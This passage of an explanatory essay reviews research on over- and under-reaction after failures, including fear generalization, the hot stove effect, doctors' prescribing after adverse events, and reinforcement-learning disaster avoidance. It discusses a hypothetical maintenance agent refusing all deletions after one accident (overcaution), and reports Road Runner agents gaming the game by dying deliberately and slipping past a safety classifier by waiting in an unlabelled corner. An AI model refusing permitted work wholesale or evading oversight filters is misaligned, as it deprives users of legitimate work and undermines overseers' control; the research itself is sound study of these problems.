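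In *Overgeneralization of Conditioned Fear as a Pathogenic Marker of Panic Disorder* (2010), Lissek and colleagues compared 19 patients with panic disorder to healthy people. The healthy participants' fear dropped steeply as the rings became less like the dangerous one, while the patients' fear declined gradually, closer to a straight line. Kaczkurkin and Lissek report the same contrast in patients with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition whose main symptom is excessive worry. An earlier laboratory study of that disorder found no such difference in behaviour or pupil responses.

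In Kaczkurkin and Lissek's own experiment with 59 students, those with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms had the same fear gradient as those with few. But in students who tended to overestimate threats, fear fell less steeply between the dangerous ring and the rings most like it.

### Wider fear or more fear

Later studies make it less certain that anxious people generalize more widely. Reinhard, Mittermeier and colleagues (2023), in *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders*, tested 39 anxious and 40 healthy young people aged 10 to 17. Participants saw two faces, one of which came before a loud scream, and four computer-made blends of the two. The anxious group found all the faces more arousing and expected more screams, but its generalization gradients had the same shape as the healthy group's. *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity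 is associated with impaired discrimination learning* also found no difference in generalization between people with panic disorder, people with other anxiety disorders and healthy people, though its task used a neutral outcome rather than an unpleasant one.

There is better evidence that anxious people are more afraid of safe things. Duits, Cath and colleagues (2015) combined 44 studies with 963 anxious patients and 1,222 other people, and found that patients were more afraid of the safe cue while they were still learning which cue was which. Stegmann, Schiele and colleagues (2019), in *Individual differences in human fear generalization*, gave a version of the face task to 1,175 healthy people and sorted them into five groups by their ratings. Group membership accounted for 83% of the variation in how aroused people felt overall, 54% in how well they separated the dangerous face from the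 safe one, and only 25% in the gradient's shape. The differences in overall arousal already appeared during the learning phase, before anyone had seen a blended face.

This resembles the earlier distinction between moving a threshold and changing discrimination. Someone who responds more strongly to every face is like a classifier with a lower threshold. Someone with a flatter gradient but the same overall level of response is more like a classifier that has become worse at discriminating. A therapist or a developer would presumably treat these problems differently, but both can look like "too much fear" when only a harmless case is tested.

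Many of the samples are also too small to settle the matter. Vanbrabant, Boddez and colleagues (2015), in *A new approach for modeling generalization gradients*, simulated experiments to check the usual statistical method. When a personality trait had no effect on the gradient, an uncorrected analysis of 20 people found an effect in 8.9% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%. When the trait had a moderate effect, the corrected analysis detected it only 12% of the time. A positive result from 19 patients is therefore weak evidence, and so is a null result from a similar number.

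If wide generalization leads to anxiety, it should predict who becomes distressed later. An earlier study of students found that it did. Carpentier, Hermans and Scheveneels (2024), in *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning*, recruited 655 first-year students and followed them up four to six months later. Generalization mostly did not predict distress, but fear of both the dangerous and the safe cue during learning seemed to. Their online task had only 12 generalization trials and used unpleasant pictures, so it may have missed a real effect. Still, it seems more likely that anxious people are more fearful in general than that they draw a wider lesson from each bad event.

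### The old danger or a new situation

On a gradient, similarity is a matter of degree. A learner may also decide that a new situation has nothing to do with the old failure, however alike the two look. Latent-cause models, which the psychologists Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv developed with colleagues, describe how it might do so. In these models, hidden causes produce what the learner observes. The learner estimates whether a familiar cause or a new one is at work in each new situation, and applies a past lesson only to the extent that the old cause seems to be present.

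In a common version, the prior probability of an old cause is proportional to the number of earlier situations it explains, and that of a new cause is proportional to a constant, α. Suppose one cause, the customer's confusing naming system, explains nine earlier jobs, and α is 1. The prior is then 90% for the old cause and 10% for a new one. The next database carries a label saying "test copy". Under the old system perhaps 2% of databases would have had such a label, and under a new one perhaps 50%. The probability that the naming system has changed is

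(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 74%

so the agent should bring only about a quarter of its old suspicion to this job. With a much larger α, it would put almost every situation down to a new cause and treat each accident as a one-off, which is a route to under-reaction. With a very small α, it would go on applying the old lesson after the circumstances had changed.

These models could also explain why fear returns. Suppose a rat hears a tone that comes before shocks, and later hears it many times without them. It may attribute the harmless tones to a new cause. It then keeps what it learned about the shocks, and its fear returns when the surroundings look like those where it was shocked. A long run of safe experiences may therefore fail to correct an over-reaction if the learner doesn't connect them with the original failure.

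### When wide caution is reasonable

A learner that cannot tell two things apart has to treat them alike, so poor perception is one good reason for a wide gradient. Fear can evidently also spread between sounds that people can tell apart, but it does not always do so. In *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues*, Norrholm, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014) taught 43 healthy people that a 500 Hz tone came before a blast of air to the throat. The next day, their startle at tones an octave higher and lower did not differ significantly from their startle at the dangerous tone, yet they clearly distinguished between the tones when asked whether a blast was coming. In a follow-up with 34 other people, the dangerous tone was 4,000 Hz, and fear did not spread even to tones an octave away.

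*Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, by Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), examined what people do to avoid a bad outcome, as well as how they feel about it. In groups of 26 and 482 volunteers, the researchers found that generalization came partly from perception and partly from people extending what they had learned about good and bad outcomes. People who generalized more from bad outcomes also reported more anxiety and intrusive thoughts, but those who generalized more from neutral outcomes did not. This fits the idea that some people draw wider lessons from harm even when they can tell the situations apart.

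However, an agent with poor perception does not always need to be more cautious. If it cannot tell ambiguous names from clear ones, it has to treat every job as average. It should then ask about either all of the jobs or none of them, depending on the size of the loss, as in the earlier calculation for all 2,000 jobs.

High stakes and cheap precautions widen the reasonable scope even for a learner with perfect perception. Let p be the risk in a situation exactly like the accident, and suppose that it declines with distance according to Shepard's curve. By the cost-ratio rule, the agent should ask whenever g(d) × p × L is larger than c, which means whenever

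d < s × ln(pL / c)

With a 5% risk, a loss of 5,000 minutes and a five-minute question, the agent should ask about anything within 3.9s of the accident. If the loss is ten times as large, or the question takes a tenth of the time, the limit rises to 6.2s. The limit grows only logarithmically, but the extra band may still contain a great many harmless jobs. In the example with four explanations, the larger loss lowers the threshold to 0.01%, so the agent should also ask about the same customer's clear names, which carry a risk of about 0.03%.

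A wide gradient in a laboratory is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Blinking hard at a harmless ring has no downside for a participant, and almost any precaution without a downside is justified under the cost-ratio rule. Outside the laboratory, avoidance usually has downsides. One of them, discussed in the next section, is that it can prevent the learner from finding out that a situation is safe.

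### What this leaves open about artificial networks

We can't predict from the studies of rats and people how a language model will generalize from a failure. The distances in Shepard's law depend on the learner. Two database names that look alike to an engineer may be far apart for a model, or the reverse. Unless we can measure those distances, we can't use the law to make predictions. A language model also lacks the expectations that evolution gave to rats. It may have learned useful ones from its training text, but that needs separate evidence.

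Small networks can reproduce the gradient. Shepard and Kannappan built one with 20 inputs arranged in order, like musical pitches, and further units that each responded to a range of neighbouring inputs. When they trained it to respond to input 10, its response to the other inputs fell off exponentially with distance from input 10. More training raised the whole curve without changing its shape, so in this network stronger learning did not generalise more widely in relative terms. But the researchers had set the connections in advance to weaken exponentially as the ranges grew wider, as the theory requires. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* likewise attributes a nearly exponential gradient to the way its network represents the inputs. A network that represents them differently could have a quite different gradient.

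Harmless examples changed how widely a learned response applied in Shepard and Kannappan's simulations. After training a network on inputs 10 and 12 with a reward, they presented input 9 without it, and the response dropped sharply between 9 and 10. In another simulation, the network could also adjust how it represented the inputs, though these representations changed much more slowly than its responses. The researchers taught it ten responses in turn, all with the same boundary between inputs that called for a response and those that did not. When they then taught it a new response from a single input, that response fell off more steeply at the old boundary. We can't tell from a network this small whether larger networks behave the same way. If they do, an agent with long practice at telling live databases from test copies would draw a narrower lesson from its next accident than an agent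 without that practice.

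## Why excessive caution does not correct itself

Someone who wrongly believes that an action is dangerous will avoid it, and so never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because someone who wrongly believes that an action is safe will probably take it again and find out.

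If the maintenance agent refuses all deletions after its accident, it is in the same position as the cat. A year later it will have made no more deletions, so its record will look as bad as it did on the day of the accident.

### A minimal case

Suppose a risky option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. A learner keeps choosing it until the average payoff it has received turns negative, then never chooses it again. Half of all learners lose on the first trial, conclude that the option is worth −1 and drop it. The other half win and estimate its value at +1, which is just as wrong, but they keep choosing it, and further trials pull their estimates towards 0.

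| Chances to try the option | Learners who have dropped it | Average estimate across all learners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 62.5% | −0.33 |
| 5 | 69% | −0.42 |
| 100 | 92% | −0.56 |

After one trial, overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Later they don't, because only the learners who overestimate the option keep trying it and correct their mistake. The bias comes entirely from when learners stop, since none of them dislikes losses more than it likes gains, and each one's estimate is the exact average of the payoffs it received.

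Dropping this option is harmless if the alternative is also worth 0. But the same learners can also drop a good option. If the risky option wins 60% of the time, it is worth +0.2 per trial, yet two thirds of the learners will eventually drop it.

Severe failures have a different pattern, with many small gains and a rare large loss. Suppose the option pays +1 in 95% of trials and −19 in the other 5%, which again averages 0. After ten chances, 60% of learners have not had a loss and believe the option is worth +1. The other 40% have had a loss and dropped the option, with estimates between −1 and −19. So most learners slightly overestimate the option, and the rest greatly underestimate it.

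Denrell worked out the general theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007). If an uncertain option has symmetric payoffs and the same average as a sure thing, a risk-neutral learner, which cares only about average payoffs, may still learn to prefer the sure thing. If the uncertain payoffs include rare large losses, the learner may come to prefer the uncertain option instead. The same way of learning can therefore make lucky agents too bold and unlucky ones too cautious.

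### Partial avoidance and rational learners

Most learners still try a disappointing option sometimes. A firm that has had bad luck with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even when a bad impression only makes the learner try the option less often.

In Denrell's example, the payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice. If those two payoffs average more than 0, it tries ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an estimate below zero. The average is negative because learners that start badly try the option fewer times afterwards, so their first two payoffs count for more in the final estimate. If a learner's first two payoffs average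 +1, their total is 2, and ten more trials add nothing on average, so it can expect to finish at 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner that starts at −1 gets only one more trial and can expect to finish at −2/3.

More generally, suppose the learner takes k trials at first, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one. If the dividing line between good and bad is the true average, the bias is

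−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias grows as payoffs become more variable. It disappears when h equals l, which is the case for a learner that decides in advance how many trials to take. It changes sign when the learner tries the option more after a bad start than after a good one.

Bayesian learners, which allow for how little evidence they have, are not too pessimistic on average. Denrell proves that the average belief across all such learners equals the average of the prior, because a rational learner cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its estimate on average. But when payoffs and priors follow bell curves, more than half of these learners still end up below that average. They hold their low estimates with little confidence, while a smaller group holds higher and better-informed ones.

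This can happen without any error in reasoning. Suppose half of all risky options are good and win 60% of the time, while the other half are bad and win 40% of the time. A learner that loses its first trial should think its option is 60% likely to be bad, and 60% of such learners do have a bad option. The next trial is then worth −0.04 on average, so a learner that cares only about the next payoff will give up. The other 40% have abandoned a good option, and they won't find out because they have stopped trying it.

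A learner that plans further ahead would try a few more times, because what it learns could be useful later. But Denrell's 2007 result holds even for learners that follow an optimal policy. Eventually, the expected loss from another trial exceeds the value of the information, and when a trial can destroy a customer's database, this may happen after a single failure. Lasting caution therefore doesn't prove that an agent has reasoned badly.

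### How strong the effect is in experiments

Rare failures also lead to the opposite error, too little caution. An event with a 1% chance per trial won't occur in most runs of 20 trials, so people who go by a few recent experiences will act as though it never happens. Psychologists call this "reliance on small samples", and they disagree about whether it matters more than the hot stove effect.

In an experiment by Barron and Erev, reliance on small samples and the hot stove effect predicted opposite choices. Each of the 48 participants chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, while the other paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. People who rely on small samples should favour the second button, because it usually pays more. The hot stove effect should lead people to choose the first, because an unlucky zero or two will put them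 off the second. Participants chose the riskier button 63% of the time, which suggests that reliance on small samples was stronger.

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the task with 42 students in Kyoto, who chose the riskier button only 48% of the time. Fujikawa concludes that the two tendencies are about equally important and cancelled each other out. That may be right, but pressing buttons at random would have given about the same result. The individual figures are more informative. Six students chose the riskier button between 1 and 14 times in 400, which looks like the hot stove effect. Two others never chose it, so they cannot have learned to avoid it from a bad experience. Most of the rest chose it more than half the time.

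Denrell (2020) says that the effect has good experimental support, and cites field data on executives' appetite for risk, as well as research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. However, Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the basic version, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They found clearer evidence when people also had to work out which features of a situation made it dangerous.

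Their 101 participants played beekeepers who could harvest honey from a hive or leave it alone. The 16 varieties of bee differed in four features, and only those with a particular combination of two features stung. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 cents if they stung. One group had to harvest from a hive to find out whether its bees were friendly. The researchers gave the other group this information about every hive, including those it avoided.

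In a later test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group's choices also fitted a single-feature rule more closely than the second group's did. An example of such a rule is avoiding every spotted bee when only spotted bees with double wings sting. Someone following that rule never learns that half of the spotted bees are friendly. The amount of feedback was not the main problem, because in a computer simulation, a learner with equally little feedback about randomly chosen hives developed no lasting bias.

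An agent may never correct a lesson that is too broad. Suppose the maintenance agent stops handling any database with an ambiguous name, when such databases are dangerous to handle only if someone has used them recently. Because it now avoids the idle ones too, it will never learn that they are safe, although it has had no accident with any of them.

### Avoidance and the persistence of fear

Fear normally fades when a signal that used to come before something unpleasant appears repeatedly without it. Psychologists call this extinction. It works only if the learner notices that nothing bad happened and has no other explanation for why.

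Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught people that a signal came before an electric shock and that pressing a button prevented it. They then presented the signal without any shocks, but let only one group keep using the button. When they later presented the signal with no button available, fear had faded as usual in the group that had gone without it. The group that had kept the button still expected shocks, and their skin still showed a strong electrical response. They could attribute the earlier absence of shocks to the button.

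Taking precautions against something that was never dangerous can maintain or even increase the belief that it is. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) gave some of their 68 students a way to protect themselves from a harmless signal. Those students kept expecting harm from it, while the other students came to expect it less. When the researchers combined these data with those of two earlier studies, for a total of 213 people, about a quarter of those who took the precaution had come to expect harm more than before, compared with hardly any of those who didn't take it.

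The kind of precaution seems to matter. The two experiments in *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) compared protection that made the unpleasant event impossible with protection that only made it milder. The first kind prevented extinction in both experiments. In the second experiment, protection that only made the event milder prevented extinction in some participants but not in others. This makes sense if people can learn from a threat that could still have occurred.

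Removing the fear does not necessarily remove the precaution. In the first experiment of *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015), 20 people learned to click a button that cancelled a shock when a lamp turned blue. The researchers then took the button away and stopped the shocks. Participants' fear rose sharply and then faded. When the button came back, they started clicking again, though less often than before. When it disappeared again, they went back to rating the blue lamp as more dangerous.

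Clicking seemed harmless, but it kept the participants from resolving their doubts. Similarly, if a company retrains an agent after an accident and also adds a filter that blocks every risky command, a year without accidents cannot show whether the retraining worked. To find out, the company would have to record which commands the agent attempted.

### Doctors' decisions after a bad outcome

Doctors have much more at stake than people in laboratory experiments, and their records let researchers compare what they did before and after a bad outcome. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) studied doctors in Ontario. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Warfarin reduces that risk by making blood less likely to clot, but it can cause severe bleeding.

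The researchers identified 530 doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin. They then compared two of each doctor's other patients, one from the 90 days before the bleed and one from the 90 days after. The share who received warfarin fell from 48.5% to 41.9%. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of a prescription were 21% lower after the bleed (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00).

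Choudhry and colleagues report a larger drop later on, with odds ratios of 0.60 for patients treated three to six months after the bleed, 0.61 for the following three months and 0.72 for the three after that. The confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that the reaction grew, but it evidently lasted for most of a year. As a check, the researchers looked at prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, heart drugs without warfarin's bleeding risk. These did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the doctors were prescribing less of everything or seeing different patients.

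Doctors also did not prescribe significantly more warfarin after a patient who was not taking it had a stroke. The researchers suggest that doctors may blame themselves more for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. However, the analysis covered only 704 doctors and could reliably detect only increases of about 30% or more in the odds of prescribing warfarin. In the first three months, a reaction as strong as the one to bleeds would have been slightly below that threshold, so the study could easily have missed it. In the following six months, an equally strong reaction would have given an odds ratio of about 1.65, which is above the confidence intervals the researchers found. Doctors therefore probably did react more strongly to bleeds, at least in that period.

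This may have been an over-reaction. The doctors were moving away from a treatment that trials had shown to work, and about 92% of the patients were at high risk of stroke under the guidelines of the time. One more bleed should hardly change anyone's estimate of a risk that trials have already measured, though it might be evidence of how well a doctor's own clinic monitors the drug. The study also did not measure whether the later patients had more strokes or fewer bleeds, so it is stronger evidence of a lasting change in behaviour than of a mistake.

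The study does not test the hot stove effect directly either. The doctors went on prescribing warfarin to many patients, so at most they resembled Denrell's learners who try an option less often. Their feedback was also lopsided, because a bleed is easy to connect to the drug but no doctor can see a stroke that warfarin prevented.

Childbirth gives a cleaner comparison because a doctor can deliver a baby in only two ways. Manasvini Singh analysed more than 86,000 births attended by 231 physicians. In the main results, given in AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions*, a physician was 3.6% more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient after complications in a vaginal delivery, and 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery after complications in a caesarean.

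*Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary on the study, adds that a complication led to switching only with the next patient, not two, three or four patients later, and only when the deliveries were no more than 72 hours apart. More severe complications led to more switching. More experienced physicians also switched more, which would be surprising if the problem were a lack of training. Switching was followed by slightly worse results for mothers and babies, including a higher chance of death.

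Singh (2021) points out in The Conversation that it is generally hard to show that a doctor has over-reacted, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The delivery data partly get around this problem. Two consecutive patients are unlikely to be similar enough for one to be a guide to the other. And if a complication did teach the physician something about caesareans in general, the lesson should still apply a week later. So the physicians' reaction is probably a real over-reaction, though a small one.

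The obstetricians' over-reaction also corrects itself. They continue to perform both kinds of delivery whatever happened in the last one, so they keep getting evidence about both. That might explain why their caution faded within days, while doctors' caution about warfarin lasted for months. But the two studies measured different decisions in different ways, and neither tested this explanation.

### Ways to get the missing evidence

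The maintenance agent gets no new evidence if it refuses to handle ambiguous names. If it asks a person, developers can record what it would have done and compare that with the person's answer. Under the Beta(1, 999) prior, the accident raised the estimated risk for an ambiguous name to 0.196%. After 980 more of these names without a wrong guess, the estimate would fall to the 0.1% threshold and the agent could soon stop asking. However, at 20 ambiguous names in every 2,000 jobs, this would take 98,000 jobs and 4,900 minutes of questions, nearly as long as recovering one lost database.

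**Re-testing at low stakes** is much faster. Developers could build 980 ambiguous cases from old records and run the agent on copies of the databases. If they let it delete live databases without supervision, they could expect to lose about two of them, if the 0.196% estimate is right. But the copies may lack whatever made the original dangerous, such as a confusing label that somebody added later.

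The experiments on fear suggest, by analogy, how to set up such a test. If the test environment blocks deletions, developers can't see the result of a mistake and learn nothing from it unless they record what each command would have deleted. A backup limits the harm while still letting people see the mistake happen. Developers should also fix the number of tests in advance, since the bias in Denrell's formula comes from stopping early after a bad start.

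**Feedback on forgone options** means finding out what would have happened if the agent had gone ahead. After each refusal, for example, somebody could check whether the database was live. Such feedback helped the beekeepers, and *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that it makes learners more willing to take risks. That can be a drawback when failures are severe. Fujikawa notes that people neglect rare events most clearly in experiments where they learn what they missed. Developers who read that hundreds of refused deletions would have been harmless may conclude that the danger was imaginary. A few of the beekeepers with full feedback harvested from nearly every hive, including dangerous ones, which is partly why their group did not earn significantly more despite choosing better. Such feedback is also often unavailable, for example to a doctor who withholds warfarin.

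**Pooled records** let companies share the trials needed to learn how risky an agent is. Suppose 99 other companies have each used the same agent on 20 ambiguous names without an accident. Adding their records lowers the estimated risk from 0.196% to 0.067%, which is below the threshold. In the minimal case, the learners' estimates average −0.33 after three chances, but the average over all their individual trials is 0, because those who carried on contribute more trials. Companies should therefore pool outcomes and the number of attempts behind them, not general impressions of whether an agent is safe.

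A group can fall into the same trap as an individual. Denrell gives the case of online reviews, where shoppers avoid a poorly reviewed product, so it gets few new reviews and its low average persists. Similarly, if every company's agent reads the shared record and stops as soon as it looks bad, no agent will add the new results that could correct it. The shared record can also mislead if the companies differ. If the customer in the example has an unusually confusing naming system, 2,000 uneventful jobs elsewhere could hide a real danger.

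**Caution that expires unless renewed** puts a time limit on the lesson. Denrell and March found that the bias against risky and new options weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. The price is that the learner persists longer with options that really are bad. (Neural networks can lose a lesson without anyone intending it, including a lesson about a disaster, which the next section covers.)

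Letting a precaution expire can be risky when the failure it guards against is severe. Suppose the rule about ambiguous names lapses for the next 2,000 jobs. On the earlier figures, the company saves 100 minutes of questions but takes on an expected loss of 196 minutes, or 1,960 with the larger loss. It also learns very little, because 20 uneventful jobs lower the estimated risk only from 0.196% to 0.192%. It makes more sense to treat the expiry date as a deadline for re-testing on copies and to keep the precaution in place until the results are in. Someone then has to review those results, because the date will make no difference if people renew precautions as readily as they approve permission prompts.

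## Reinforcement learning agents that must avoid disasters

A reinforcement learning agent can learn to avoid a disaster, do so for a long time, and then cause it again. This happens partly because an agent that avoids a disaster stops collecting examples of it, and a neural network tends to lose what it learned from examples that are no longer in its training data. Researchers call this forgetting, and it is a form of under-reaction that appears only after the agent seems to have learned to avoid the disaster.

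### How a disaster drops out of the data

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied forgetting in the deep Q-network, or DQN. This is a neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect in total if it takes a given action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Training then moves that estimate towards a target:

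target = reward just received + highest estimate for the next situation

(This leaves out a discount that makes later rewards count for less.) The agent keeps its recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

Suppose the buffer holds the latest million steps, and the agent makes one 32-sample update per step. A single disaster then appears in about 32 updates before newer steps replace it. Those updates keep the estimate for the fatal action low. Once the disaster has left the buffer, updates for other situations still change the weights that produce this estimate, so it can drift upwards, with nothing to correct it until the agent tries the fatal action again. An agent that stored its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each situation, would not have this problem, but tables become impractically large outside simple tasks.

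This is also why a larger penalty doesn't help. A penalty of −10,000 has a stronger effect than −100 in each of those 32 updates, but neither has any once the disaster has left the buffer. Keeping every step forever only slows the forgetting, because the disaster makes up an ever smaller share of the data.

Lipton and colleagues invented a game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem in its simplest form. A player moves left or right in small steps on a slope that rises to the right. The reward at each step equals the player's height, so the best places are just short of the right-hand edge, but a player who goes over the edge dies. The solution is to move left above a certain point and right below it. The DQN soon found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. The DQN also kept failing at a constant rate in Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing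 a pole on a moving cart.

The researchers tried keeping examples of disasters and training the agent on them more often, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They suspect that the agent also has to learn about the situations that lead up to a disaster.

### Intrinsic fear

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a disaster within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. When a disaster occurs, the agent puts the steps within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the earlier steps of that run into a safe buffer. Because disasters are rare, it never has to discard anything from the danger buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers, so danger examples make up half of its training data however long ago the last disaster was.

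The fear model then changes the DQN's learning target:

target = reward + highest estimate for the next situation − λ × F(next situation)

where F is the estimated probability of disaster and λ is the fear factor, which sets how much fear counts. The DQN may still forget the disaster itself, but each update now includes a fresh warning about it. To keep training stable, the researchers raised λ gradually from zero.

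The fear radius sets how many steps before a failure the agent learns to fear. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model signaled danger only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild danger from severe danger. The researchers widened the radius to 20 steps. A maintenance agent with too small a radius would likewise fear the delete command only once it was already running.

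In both toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than ordinary DQNs. In Adventure Seeker, all of them stopped dying within 14 runs. The results from three Atari games, in which each lost life counted as a disaster, are harder to interpret, and only Asteroids provides good evidence that the method prevents disasters. In that game, the agents with intrinsic fear scored more points and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often, perhaps because they had found a way to trade lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, whereas the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. This large improvement shows faster learning more than better memory.

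### What fear can cost

Subtracting fear from the reward could make an agent too timid. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it can lose this way. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let ε be the share of steps that the best ordinary policy spends in the feared zone. Fear costs that policy at most λε per step. The policy that is best once fear counts must do at least as well on the reduced reward, and its real reward can't be lower than its reduced reward, because fear only subtracts. Therefore

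reward lost per step ≤ λ × ε

With a fear factor λ of 0.5, which the researchers used for the Atari games, an agent loses at most 0.005 per step if the best policy enters the zone 1% of the time. If the zone is drawn so wide that the best policy enters it 20% of the time, the limit rises to 0.1, a tenth of the highest possible reward. The actual loss may be much smaller. But the limit is of little use when λ is large. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so the limit reaches 1, the entire reward, once the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in the zone.

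The proof also assumes a perfect fear model. A second theorem covers a fear model learned from examples. Its error term shrinks with more examples, but it includes a factor of 3,200 divided by the number of examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the model has at least several thousand. After one disaster, an agent with a fear radius of five has only five dangerous examples. If the agent fears too wide a zone, the hot stove effect may preserve the mistake, because the safe buffer gains examples only from places the agent still visits.

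### Forgetting a very large penalty

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested large penalties. They defined certain events in three Atari games as disasters, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than the total reward an agent could collect in a game, so a disaster could never be worthwhile. The agents caused far fewer disasters than agents without any oversight, which caused more than 10,000 in each game. But the rate for these penalized agents did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

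The researchers investigated the cause in Pong by counting how often an agent attempted disastrous moves, which a filter blocked. They then switched off learning to test whether forgetting was responsible, and made the agent always take its most probable action to test whether random choices were.

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning off |
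|---|---|---|
| At random, following its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With the randomness removed, the agent attempted a disaster about once in 13 games while it was still learning, up from once in 83. Switching off learning cut the rate both with and without the randomness, which strongly suggests that forgetting was the main problem. The network's probabilities fit this explanation. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a disastrous action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent is safe for practical purposes at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would probably repeat the disaster within a few attempts.

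Developers can therefore preserve what an agent has learned by ending training at a good moment, but the agent then learns nothing from its next failure. These networks were also small and each learned only one game, so the problem may be milder in other systems. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that language-model agents keep what they learned in safety training when later training rewards helpfulness.

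### Letting a filter remember

Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate classifier to block disastrous actions. A person first watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked each disastrous action before it took effect. The classifier learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over permanently. Because the classifier had stopped training, it still blocked these actions even if the agent later forgot the danger.

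In Pong and Space Invaders, this prevented every disaster without making the agents noticeably worse at the games. In Pong, the same classifier also stopped other agents from causing disasters, including one trained to seek them out. The researchers had set the classifier's threshold low to miss as few disasters as possible, accepting false positives as a result.

Road Runner was harder. Agents can exploit a flaw in this game by dying at the right moment, which lets them repeat an easy level and collect more points. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, which the classifier did not label as dangerous. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame,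 compared with 0.005 without any oversight. A few labelling mistakes had therefore accounted for most of the remaining deaths, though the corrected classifier still did not prevent them all.

The main obstacle is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = time per label × situations watched per dangerous one × dangerous examples needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours, because the agent was a beginner that kept attempting disasters. Once it had learned to avoid them, only about one situation in 100,000 was dangerous, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The examples needed to make an agent safe take longer to collect when it already behaves well, so it may be quicker to stage disasters in a simulation than to wait for a competent agent to attempt them.

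### Fear learned from somebody else's examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave an agent examples of danger in advance. The agent had to walk to a goal in a simulated street scene called Sidewalk. Stepping into the road ended the run without a penalty, so the agent got no direct signal that this was a mistake. The researchers supplied 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching danger and 38 of an agent moving safely. A network with an external memory compared the agent's last few views with these sequences, and the agent received a penalty when its views resembled the dangerous ones by more than a set threshold.

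| Training method | Average steps before the run ended (maximum 150) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear of single images | 61 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 |

The low and middle thresholds kept the agent out of the road for longer, but the high threshold, which punished only close matches, did not. A penalty that applies nearly everywhere can evidently make a disaster more attractive. Fear of single images backfired because it gave the agent a small penalty almost all the time, and stepping into the road was the quickest way to stop the penalties.

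The paper's abstract says its agents can solve such tasks, but none did so reliably. Their average reward for reaching the goal was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, in which they believe people store too many irrelevant features of a threat. This is only an analogy, and the middle threshold produced runs at least as long as the low one. The experiment suggests that a few dozen examples can make an agent avoid something. It is weaker evidence that they can make it avoid the right things and still do its job.

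### Limits on risk

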